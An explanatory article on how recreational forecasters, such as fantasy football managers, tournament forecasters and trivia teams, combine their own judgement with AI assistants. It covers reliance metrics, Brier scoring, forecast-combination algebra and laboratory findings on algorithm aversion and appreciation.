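# Human judgement and AI assistants in recreational forecasting: who does the work and who decides

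## The pastimes, the stages of a decision and the ways to share them

Recreational forecasting is predicting, for enjoyment and usually for a score, things that nobody yet knows, such as which striker will play well on Saturday or whether a parliament will pass a bill. It includes fantasy sports, public forecasting tournaments and small bets. Trivia and correspondence chess are similar. A trivia answer already exists and a chess position is fully visible, but the player still has to commit to an answer or a move while unsure, and finds out later how good it was.

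People who enjoy these pastimes can now use chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, along with more specialised programs, and they vary widely in how much of the work they hand over. Often they use these tools on the condition that they make the *final decision* themselves, either because a contest's rules require it or because of their own idea of what the game is for. The final decision is the choice that the player submits and the contest scores, whether a line-up, a probability, a move or an answer.

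### Five decisions

In fantasy football, entrants ("managers") pick imaginary teams of real footballers and score points for what those players do in real matches. Fantasy Premier League (FPL), the English league's official game, had over 13 million registered teams in 2025–26, as Reuters reported in *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap but elite humans still hold the edge* (2026). For each round of matches, the manager chooses a captain, whose points count double.

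Entrants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of March. An entrant who leans towards yes has to decide whether that means 60% or 75%. Trivia players give a single answer. At a tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Correspondence chess players have days for each move. If a chess program rates two moves as equal, the player still has to choose between, say, trading queens for a quiet ending and keeping the game complicated. A bettor considering £5 on a home win, at odds that return £12.50 if the home side wins, has to judge whether the chance of a home win is better than 40%, where the bet breaks even (0.4 × £12.50 = £5).

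These decisions are good material for studying how people work with AI, partly because the usual material is weak. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people take AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay users or crowd workers, and only five had tasks from leisure, sports or the arts. Trivia players and fantasy managers, by contrast, know their task and care about it. The 23 players whom Gor and colleagues studied had between one and more than seven years of competitive experience, and they came for the competition; the top three teams won gift cards of $150, $100 and $50. FPL's prizes are match tickets and replica kits. Betting is a partial exception because players risk their own money, but in the other pastimes a mistake has minor consequences and somebody always records the result.

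Playing is voluntary, as is taking advice, and much of the pleasure is in choosing. Galin Ananiev, who runs the ticketing firm SeatPin, says in Goal's *Fantasy Premier League expert warns managers of classic Gameweek 1 blunders* (2026) that a fantasy team "reflects a manager's own judgement and the time they've invested". That is company publicity, but players write similar things unprompted. In a comment under Skonto Rigga's article *FPL to launch AI 'assistant manager' in 2025/26* (2025), one reader complained that followers of a popular projection tool assume it is always right, so they call anyone who beats it lucky and nobody takes responsibility for a decision. A manager who turns down advice that would have scored better may therefore know that and not mind, but the points total would be the same if the manager had simply misjudged.

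Points are also noisy, because a good captain can score poorly in a match and a season contains only 38 captain choices. Max Doshay, a clinical psychologist whom Goal quotes, warns managers about outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of its reasoning.

### One captain choice, stage by stage

Older work on automation ranked systems on a single scale of ten levels, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also considered what kind of work the machine takes over. They distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, or not at all. A 2026 review of hospital software, *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, still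 uses this scheme to sort its tools. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the person's work as well as taking over some of it.

A manager choosing a captain for the opening round, or Gameweek, of the 2026–27 season first needs to know the fixtures, injuries, probable line-ups and who has been scoring. An assistant can collect all this in seconds. The game's own FPL Companion, the subject of an interview by Smith (2026), *Fantasy Premier League Companion gives managers a new tool for success*, draws on match statistics and the game's internal data, and can answer questions such as which striker takes the most shots.

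Analysis turns the collected facts into a comparison. RotoWire's *FPL Gameweek 1 2026/27* (2026) projected 7.45 points for Bruno Fernandes, 7.35 for Erling Haaland and 7.03 for Bukayo Saka. The captain's points count twice, so by these projections a manager who owns all three would score 0.1 points more by captaining Fernandes instead of Haaland, and 0.42 more by captaining him instead of Saka.

The projections are too close to settle the choice. RotoWire's own writer recommended Haaland and called him the highest-projected player on the board, but the table below that remark had another player higher. Expected playing time might separate the candidates, and the projection handles it badly. Saka was returning late from the World Cup, and Jonas Sand Labakk, the 2023–24 FPL champion, told Reuters that models miss most on expected playing time and that a person's input counts there. Playing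 time matters all the more for a captain because, according to the Premier League's *FPL basics explained* (2024), the vice-captain inherits the double points only if the captain does not appear at all. A captain who comes on for the last ten minutes still counts as captain and will probably score few points. So a manager with a sound hunch about Saka's fitness can still add something, even after leaving the rest of the analysis to a machine.

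Acting is the small part. The manager selects the captain and saves the team before the deadline, 90 minutes before the first match.

People hand over different stages of a decision to AI. Marcus Adebayo, a London project manager whom Reuters interviewed, lets Gemini do the "structural heavy lifting" but picks the team himself, so he keeps both the choosing and the acting. For its experimental FPL teams, the sports marketing firm Scout Digital gives each chatbot the same instructions every week. The chatbot makes the decision, and in most cases a member of staff logs in to carry it out, a step that involves no judgement.

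A manager can also share the choice itself. The Companion does not predict points, but when a player gets injured it offers several replacements with data for each, and the manager picks from them. Shortlists like this are older than chatbots. Fantasy Football Scout's *Who is the best captain for FPL Gameweek 25?* (2026) covers a reader poll, player statistics, projections and another site's ratings, then lists a top three. A reader who always captains the first name on such a list leaves nearly all of the decision to a columnist.

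A *research aid*, at one end of this range, is an AI that finds, sorts or checks information while the person forms the judgement. A *decision substitute*, at the other end, is an AI whose answer becomes the final decision without the person's own judgement shaping it. The same program can be either. Someone who asks the Companion "Which striker takes the most shots?" is using it as an aid, while someone who asks "Who should I have in my team this week?" and copies the reply is using it as a substitute.

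### Delegation and adoption

A person can make an AI's choice their own in two ways, which call for different skills. *Delegation* means letting the AI act before seeing what it will do, while *adoption* means seeing the AI's answer and then choosing whether to use it. Gor and colleagues built their trivia tournament around this distinction.

Some of its questions were races, in which any player, including the AI teammates, could interrupt the reader and answer. The humans could control the AIs only by muting them beforehand. This was delegation, because the team had to judge how reliable an AI was in general without knowing what it would say. Other questions involved adoption, because the humans agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and then chose the team's final answer. On the boron and fluorine question, the humans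 had said nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, after reasoning correctly but making an arithmetic mistake, and the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen and won the ten points.

A fantasy manager delegates by telling a program to set the captain every week, and adopts by asking it for a captain on Friday and then deciding whether to accept its answer. Adoption gives the manager more information, because they can inspect the particular answer, but this helps only if they do. A manager who asks 38 times a season and accepts every answer without thinking is formally adopting but using the program as a decision substitute.

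### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* is following AI advice when one's own judgement would have been better. *Under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that was better than one's own judgement. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what the person would have answered alone, so in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again.

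| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person keeps own answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Well-placed self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Well-placed reliance on the AI |
| Right | Right | The answers match, so there is nothing to switch to | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The nitrogen team, whose AI said carbon, falls under the left-hand outcome in the top row. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. From the rest they compute two rates: how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A person who always switches scores 100% on the first rate and zero on the second.

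Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies instead used an older method based only on the advice and the final answer. Under that method, people count as over-reliant even if they had already chosen the same wrong answer before the AI gave it. Rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the more basic practice of judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 70 of them, and nothing in the questions hints at which 70. The best policy is to follow the AI every time and get 70 right. If the person instead follows it on 70 questions picked at random, they get 58 right on average: 49 from following the AI when it was right and 9 from rejecting it when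 it was wrong. The person's only fault is following the AI too seldom, yet the table would record 21 errors of over-reliance as well as 21 of under-reliance.

Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then divide any shortfall into points lost because that share was too high or too low, and points lost because the person followed the AI on the wrong occasions. The table is still useful for describing single cases, but assessing someone's judgement with it requires many cases and some idea of what the person could have known.

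### Scoring a probability

Probabilities do not fit the table as they stand, because "70%" is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Forecasters instead use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that does not as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, whatever the outcomes.

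Suppose a forecaster says 70% about many events and seven in ten of them happen. The average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, only 0.04 better than that of someone who always says 50%. Real knowledge can improve the score by as little as that, and it takes many questions for the difference to show. If the forecaster exaggerates and says 90% about the same events, the average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first part is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so forecasters can expect their best score by giving their honest estimate.

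When a forecast is a probability, a person can also adopt part of an AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual measure, the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance someone moves towards the advice. A forecaster who starts at 40%, sees an AI's 70% and settles on 55% has a weight of 0.5. If the event happens, the forecaster's squared error is about 0.20, compared with 0.36 for the original number and 0.09 for the AI's, so moving further would have been better. If it does not happen, the errors are about 0.30, 0.16 and 0.49, and staying at 40% would have been better. Since the same decision can look like too little or too much reliance depending on one outcome, there is good reason to distrust either label until many such decisions can be averaged.

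That averaging used to favour the person by default. Now that AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, it may not. A player who insists on deciding could improve the AI's answer, make it worse, or just approve it unchanged.

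## Theory: when a person's last word can improve on the AI

A player who sees an AI's answer and then makes the final decision can gain from the AI in two senses. *Augmentation* means that a person does better with an AI than without it. *Synergy* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. A weak forecaster who copies a strong AI gets a lot of augmentation but no synergy. Laboratory experiments often find that the pair does worse than the AI alone, so synergy is the harder test for a player who insists on making the final decision. School algebra shows when a player can pass it.

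### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a person and an AI estimate the same quantity, such as the chance of an event or the points a striker will score, and neither is systematically too high or too low. *H* is the person's average squared error and *A* is the AI's, so their typical error sizes are √*H* and √*A*. The correlation *r* between their errors is 1 if the person's error is always the same positive multiple of the AI's, 0 if the errors are unrelated, and negative if one estimate tends to be too high when the other is too low.

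The person submits a mixture, with weight *w* on the AI's number and 1 − *w* on their own. The mixture's average squared error is

(1 − *w*)²*H* + *w*²*A* + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*,

where *C* = *r*√(*HA*) is the covariance, the average product of the two errors. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weights:

- on the AI, (*H* − *C*) / (*H* + *A* − 2*C*)
- on the person, (*A* − *C*) / (*H* + *A* − 2*C*)

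The denominator is the average squared gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The person's weight is therefore positive only if *C* is smaller than *A*, or equivalently if *r* < √*A*/√*H*. This means a person who is less accurate than the AI should get some weight only if the correlation is below the AI's error size divided by the person's.

If a person has an error size of 0.30 and an AI has 0.20, then *H* = 0.09, *A* = 0.04 and the threshold is 0.67. With *r* = 0.3, *C* = 0.018 and the best weight on the AI is 0.072/0.094, or about 0.77. The squared error falls from 0.040 for the AI alone to about 0.035, so the person's opinion improves the forecast even though their errors are 50% larger than the AI's. A plain average of the two gives 0.0415, which is far better than the person alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

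| Correlation *r* | Best weight on the AI | Squared error at that weight | Squared error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.0277 | 0.0325 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.0349 | 0.0415 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0525 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0565 |

When *r* is 0.8, the formula gives the person a weight of −0.24. If the AI's forecast were 60% and the person's 50%, the best answer would be about 62%, which is further from the person's forecast than the AI's is. At this correlation the person's errors are roughly a magnified copy of the AI's, so the gap between the two forecasts shows which way both have missed. The gain would be tiny (0.038 against 0.040) and would depend on knowing *r* well, so in practice this person should follow the AI.

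Even when a person's forecast deserves some weight, they can give it too much. The squared error is symmetrical around the best weight, so the person improves on the AI only if their weight is less than twice the best one. With *r* = 0.3 that limit is 0.47, so an even split just fails. The correlation below which the person deserves any weight also falls as the AI improves. If the AI's error size halved to 0.10 and the person's stayed at 0.30, the correlation would have to be below 0.33.

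The *w* in this algebra is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance that someone moves towards the AI's number. A forecaster who starts at 40%, sees an AI's 70% and wants a weight of 0.77 should submit 63%, since 23/30 is about 0.77. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of people working with chat assistants, used cut-offs of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 to classify such weights as reliance or not. With a cut-off of 0.99, the forecaster who submits 63% would not count as having relied on the AI, even though the weight is right.

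### Estimating the weights

So far we have assumed that the player knows *H*, *A* and *r*. Bates and Granger published the formula for two forecasts in 1969, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of later work, notes that the covariances are usually unknown and have to be estimated. Simple averages often beat the estimated "optimal" weights, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) gives one explanation, that an estimated best weight can be further from the true one than an even split is. Averaging is a good default for forecasters of similar accuracy, but a poor one for a player who is much less accurate than the AI. For example, two people with error sizes of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.3 cut their squared error from 0.040 to 0.026 by averaging.

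A player with a record of yes-or-no forecasts can test whether their own forecasts deserve any weight. For each resolved question, they multiply the AI's forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0) by the AI's forecast minus their own. The average of these products estimates *A* − *C*, the numerator of the person's weight. It is positive if the AI tends to be too high where it was above the player and too low where it was below. With the error sizes above, *r* = 0.3 and events that are really toss-ups, the average should be 0.022, but single products have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The player therefore needs roughly 230 questions before the average is likely to be two standard errors above zero.

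The correlation also depends on how the player works. Suppose that reading the AI's research first cuts the player's error size from 0.30 to 0.24 but raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7, because the player now relies on the same facts and misses the same things. The player's own squared error falls from 0.090 to 0.058, but the squared error of the best mixture of the two forecasts rises from 0.035 to 0.039. These numbers are invented, and a very good research aid could improve both the player's forecast and the mixture. But a player who hopes to add something to the AI's forecast has a reason to write down their own number before asking for help.

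### Not knowing how good the AI is

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can safely do without knowing how good the AI is. In their model, the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how the AI's answers usually relate to their own, since anyone can put hundreds of questions to a chatbot and compare. But the person doesn't have enough resolved outcomes to learn how closely the AI's answers track the truth. They therefore consider a range of possibilities and look for a rule that beats their unaided forecast in every one.

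The rule starts with the person's own forecast and adds a small multiple of the AI's surprise, meaning the part of the AI's answer that the person could not have predicted from their own. This helps if the surprises point towards the truth, and Byun and Wilder show that the covariance between surprise and truth equals

δ*V* − γ.

Here δ is the covariance of the AI's answers with the truth, *V* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error, and γ is the covariance of the two sets of errors. If the errors are negatively correlated, γ is negative, so subtracting it can only help. The person can then be sure of a gain just by knowing that the AI's answers rise at least a little when the truth does. If the errors are positively correlated, knowing this is not enough, because the AI may be making the same mistake when it agrees with the person.

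For positive correlation the exact condition is γ < δ*V*, where δ now stands for the smallest value the person thinks possible and γ for the largest. If δ is 0.05 and 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts is error, γ must stay below 0.02. For a better forecaster, with 10% error, γ must stay below 0.005. So the more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be before using the AI is certain to help. The guaranteed fall in squared error is (δ*V* − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's answers, and it shrinks quickly as γ approaches δ*V*. A person who knew the AI's quality exactly would not face this limit and could gain from any surprise that carried information.

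This guarantees augmentation, meaning an improvement on the person alone. A player with a strong AI could meet the condition, follow the rule and still lose to someone who copied the AI. But the algebra is the same whichever forecaster is human, so a player can instead start from the AI's forecast, if its probabilities are well calibrated, and treat their own opinion as the signal of unknown quality. The same condition then shows when a small nudge towards their own view is sure to improve on the AI. *V* becomes the share of error in the AI's forecasts, so the room for a safe nudge shrinks as the AI gets better.

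Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation. They used 7,383 expert forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions drawn from data series and prediction markets, and asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for its own forecasts. The model's errors correlated with the experts' at 0.963. Changing the prompt mostly failed to lower this. Telling the model to estimate the human error and correct for it gave 0.995, and asking it to reason differently from a human's written rationale gave 0.985. Only a prompt asking for an "unreasonable prediction", in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, lowered the correlation much, to 0.498. Even then, adding the model's forecasts to the best rescaling of the human ones lowered the squared error only from 0.154 to 0.153.

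Luck raises the figure of 0.963, because errors measured against outcomes of 0 or 1 include luck that affects both forecasters equally. If every event in the earlier example were a toss-up, luck would add 0.25 to *H*, to *A* and to *C*. The correlation of 0.3 would then be measured as 0.85, and the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.92. The best weights would not change, because the added amounts cancel. A high correlation on yes-or-no questions therefore proves little until it is compared with the threshold.

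The raw scores are also odd. The experts' squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always answering 50%. GPT-5 improved to 0.216 when told to be unreasonable. Skilled forecasters do not do as badly as 0.514, so the forecasts and outcomes may not have lined up properly in the data. There is little reason to trust the ForecastBench correlations until somebody repeats the measurement.

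Byun and Wilder's other test looks sounder. GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and its errors correlated with human ones at only 0.216. The contrarian prompt changed this to −0.338, the only sign change in 12 combinations of prompt and task. It also raised the squared error of the model's own predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351. The combination with human forecasts nevertheless improved slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049, because the model now tended to miss in different directions from the humans.

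Weights learned in one area may not carry over to another. When Byun and Wilder fitted weights on other survey topics and applied them to immigration attitudes, the squared error was about six times that of weights fitted on immigration attitudes themselves. On several other topics, transferring the weights did not increase the error. A player who has learned how far to trust an AI on elections should probably relearn this for football.

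### What one outcome can show

A forecaster who moves from 40% to an AI's 70% has made a sound decision if 70% is the true chance. The event will still fail to happen three times in ten, and anyone judging by that result would call the move over-reliance.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this way of judging *outcome-graded*. They imagine an AI giving the same advice on two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so outcome grading makes it right to follow the AI on one application and wrong on the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, under which following the AI is appropriate if one should expect it to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

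The number of questions needed to tell which of two forecasters is better depends on how far apart their forecasts are. If the true chance is 70% on every question, a forecaster who always stays at 40% will still be ahead of one who adopts 70% about 15% of the time after ten questions, and about 5% of the time after twenty. Most disagreements between a good forecaster and a good AI are much smaller than these 30 points, so it takes correspondingly more questions for luck to even out.

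### Wrong amount or wrong occasions

Even a long record needs careful reading. Suppose a player disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions about football. Sixty are about league statistics, and the AI is right on 80% of them. The other 40 are about local team news, and the player is right on 60% of them. The player follows the AI on 45 of the statistics questions and 25 of the team-news questions.

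| Policy | Times following the AI | Right answers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 0 | 36 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 64 |
| What the player did | 70 | 58 |
| Best choice of 70 occasions | 70 | 70 |
| Best policy overall | 60 | 72 |

Guo and colleagues' measure can be calculated from this table. The best policy is to follow the AI on statistics and one's own judgement on team news, which scores 72. The player followed the AI ten times too often, and somebody who followed it equally often but on the best possible occasions would score 70. The two points lost are the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI the wrong number of times. The remaining 12 points, from 70 down to 58, are the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that a perfect judge could add to the better of the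 two fixed policies, here 72 − 64 = 8, so the losses are 0.25 and 1.5.

The same player instead looks over-reliant in the right-or-wrong counts of Schemmer and colleagues. The player switched to the AI's answer on 46 of the 64 questions where the AI was right (72%) and kept their own answer on 12 of the 36 where they were right themselves (33%). Trusting the AI less across the board would not fix this, and the player would gain six points by always following it. Even the best policy in the table gets 28 questions wrong, and each of these would be counted as an error of reliance.

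Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment has this difficulty. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a program that was right 86% of the time in general. But each person saw a selection of 16 reviews on which the program was right only half the time. Without explanations, people who had been wrong switched to correct advice 30% of the time, and people who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 72% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues read the 30% as severe under-reliance. Yet people were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so for these reviews ignoring the program was better than always following it. When the program highlighted the words behind its verdict, the 30% rose to 39% and the 72% hardly changed. Final accuracy was 56.3%, not significantly better than that of people alone.

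Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. The pairs achieved synergy. Bansal's team suspected that the AI's explanations had made people rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but Guo and colleagues found that this lowered performance very little. Nearly all the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. They also reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment where the AI was so much better than the participants that a perfect judge of when to follow it would barely have beaten the AI alone, so no interface could have produced much synergy.

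Their framework assumes that the person picks one of two answers, and they acknowledge that it does not fit forecasts where people can settle somewhere in between. The weight of 0.77 in the earlier example allows for such forecasts, but it is the same for every question. A forecaster who knows where the AI is weak can do better than the 0.035 that a constant weight allows by giving the AI less weight on those questions and more on others.

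### Telling good advice from bad

Past accuracy alone cannot supply that knowledge. As Fok and Weld point out, a person who defers to whichever party has the better record gets the same score as that party. It is more useful to know where the AI fails, as in their example of a photographer who trusts the camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow. Similarly, a fantasy manager might override the AI when a player's playing time is in doubt.

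Sometimes a person can check the answer itself, as in Fok and Weld's example of a maze. Finding a way through takes effort, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. An AI can then help even if it is usually wrong. Somebody who is right 80% of the time will reach 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, if they recognise and take every correct answer it gives and work alone otherwise. In Fok and Weld's tally of 29 tasks from earlier studies, the explanation let people verify the answer in five, one of which was trivia. In all five, the person and AI together did better than either alone. They also did so in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence worked as well without the explanation.

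Pastimes differ in how easily a person can check the AI's answer. A correspondence chess player can play through a line that supposedly wins a piece, and a trivia player who has forgotten a name may recognise it on sight. A forecaster can't check a 70% probability before the event but can check the reasoning behind it, and Fok and Weld allow that an explanation sometimes exposes a fatal flaw. If an assistant recommends a fantasy captain on the assumption that he will start, and his club has just announced that he is injured, the manager has good grounds to overrule it. A rationale that merely sounds thin is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong, because an AI can be right for a bad reason and can also give a plausible rationale for a wrong answer.

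## Laboratory experiments on taking advice from algorithms

Knowing how much weight an AI's answer deserves doesn't help a player much if they won't give it that weight. Accounts of this reluctance go back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing simple statistical formulas with human judges on questions such as who would break parole. The formulas predicted better, but many clinicians didn't believe it. Decades passed before anyone tested this distrust properly. The experiments that followed mostly used formulas and classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), which are much simpler than the chat assistants of 2026. But their participants, like players, had to choose between their own opinion and a machine's.

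### Watching the algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on how people respond to a formula after watching it make predictions. In the first, 361 participants played business-school admissions officers. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated each student's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model also estimated each student's percentile from the same facts.

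A quarter of the participants began with 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another quarter saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third quarter made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the rest had no practice. Everyone then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten more students. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer. Participants who chose the model were delegating, since nobody had yet seen its ten forecasts.

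People who had seen the model forecast chose it less often than people who had not, although it was the better forecaster. On the paid forecasts, the model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which human errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. This group was still among the least likely to choose it.

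Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the person's larger errors lowered confidence in the person in only one. Part of the reason may be that people start out expecting too much. In the larger airline experiment, participants with no practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17, but the true figures were about 6 and 2. Participants also thought a person would learn from mistakes and improve with practice more than a model would, which is a reason to forgive the person's errors.

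### A small right to adjust

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people change a model's forecasts. In a laboratory, 288 participants forecast the maths-test percentiles of 20 real high-school students, knowing that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

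In an online version with 816 people, 47% chose to use a model whose forecasts they could not change. The share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% at 5 and 68% at 2, so the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. Those allowed 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average, while the model's average error was 17.5 percentiles.

Adjusting the model's forecasts did little to improve accuracy. In a final experiment, people made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then picked a method for ten more. Those who picked limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles and those who picked the unaltered model by 18.2, not a significant difference. People who adjusted freely missed by 20.3, and people who ignored the model by 24.5. Since participants picked their own method, some of these gaps may reflect differences between the people who picked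 each one. But the researchers had decided at random whether to offer limited or free adjustment, and people offered limited adjustment did better. Letting people adjust the model slightly therefore produced augmentation, mainly by getting them to use the model at all, but no clear synergy.

Satisfaction also fell less among people who had been able to adjust the forecasts in the first round when they learned how large the errors were. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way.

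Some participants could change the model's forecasts by any amount, but only in 10 of the 20 cases. In the airline task, this option was as popular as small adjustments to every forecast, but it worked less well, and participants who had it did no better than those who could change nothing. A tournament forecaster can make a small adjustment, such as moving an AI's 70% to 67%, but a fantasy manager who disagrees about the captain can only replace one player with another, which is closer to overruling the model outright. Large changes can improve forecasts when the person knows something the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies where experts' large adjustments reduced errors and their small ones did not help.

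### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice under different labels. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. The advice was the average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to earlier participants or to an algorithm that had processed those guesses. The weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

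Results were similar for forecasts. When participants predicted where songs would stand in the next Billboard chart, they gave a weight of 0.37 to advice from the algorithm and 0.21 to advice from people. They gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting whether two strangers would find each other attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted that participants would give more weight to advice from people.

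People still gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged the guesses of 314 people. One person's guess adds almost nothing to an average of that size, so the best policy was to copy the advice, but participants moved their own guesses only about a third of the way toward it.

Experts changed their estimates less in response to advice. Logg and colleagues gave the weight question, a business forecast and two geopolitical forecasts to 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers. The professionals discounted advice from any source, and when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate than the online workers. This is weak evidence that they were wrong to distrust the advice, because there were only three forecasts and the advice on one of them gave 12% to an event that happened.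 On the Brier scale used here (Logg and colleagues count both outcomes, which doubles the figures), the advice averaged 0.34 over the three forecasts, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Why the results differ

Logg and colleagues consider their results consistent with the 2015 experiments. Their participants had never seen the algorithm fail. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also either preferred it or were about evenly split.

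They also tested whether it matters who the alternative to the algorithm is, using the 2015 airline task. Some people chose between the algorithm and another participant, and others between the algorithm and themselves. The shares choosing the algorithm can be compared with those from the 2016 experiments, where people knew the model's average error before they chose.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | What people knew of its errors | Chose the algorithm |
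|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, airline ranks | Another participant | Nothing | 88% |
| Same | Themselves | Nothing | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2016), airline ranks | Themselves | Average error | 47% |
| Same, each forecast adjustable by up to 5 ranks | Themselves | Average error | 75% |

The fall from 88% to 66% can be attributed to the change of rival, because the researchers assigned the rival at random. The further fall to 47% is only suggestive, because it comes from a separate experiment in which people committed to 20 forecasts instead of one.

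Weight of advice also measures something different from the choice experiments: how far people move towards advice, rather than whether they delegate the decision. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate has given it more weight than people give most human advisers, but less than they gave their own guess. They might well choose their own guess if they had to pick one. "Appreciation" in Logg and colleagues' title therefore means preferring an algorithm's advice to other people's, which is little evidence that anyone would hand over a decision.

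### Pooling 106 experiments

People can use an algorithm without improving on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether they do improve on it by pooling the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments came from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and they yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the arrangement most players want.

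The experiments scored performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *S*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two conditions, and *S* is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. *J* corrects for small samples. It is roughly 1 − 3/(4*n* − 9), where *n* is the total number of people, or about 0.98 for two groups of 20. If the standard deviation on a quiz is 10 right answers, a *g* of 0.5 means that one condition averaged about 5 more right answers than the other.

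People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). In the quiz, that would be about six more right answers, enough to lift an average player above roughly three-quarters of unaided players. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23), so on average there was augmentation but no synergy. Results varied widely around the average.

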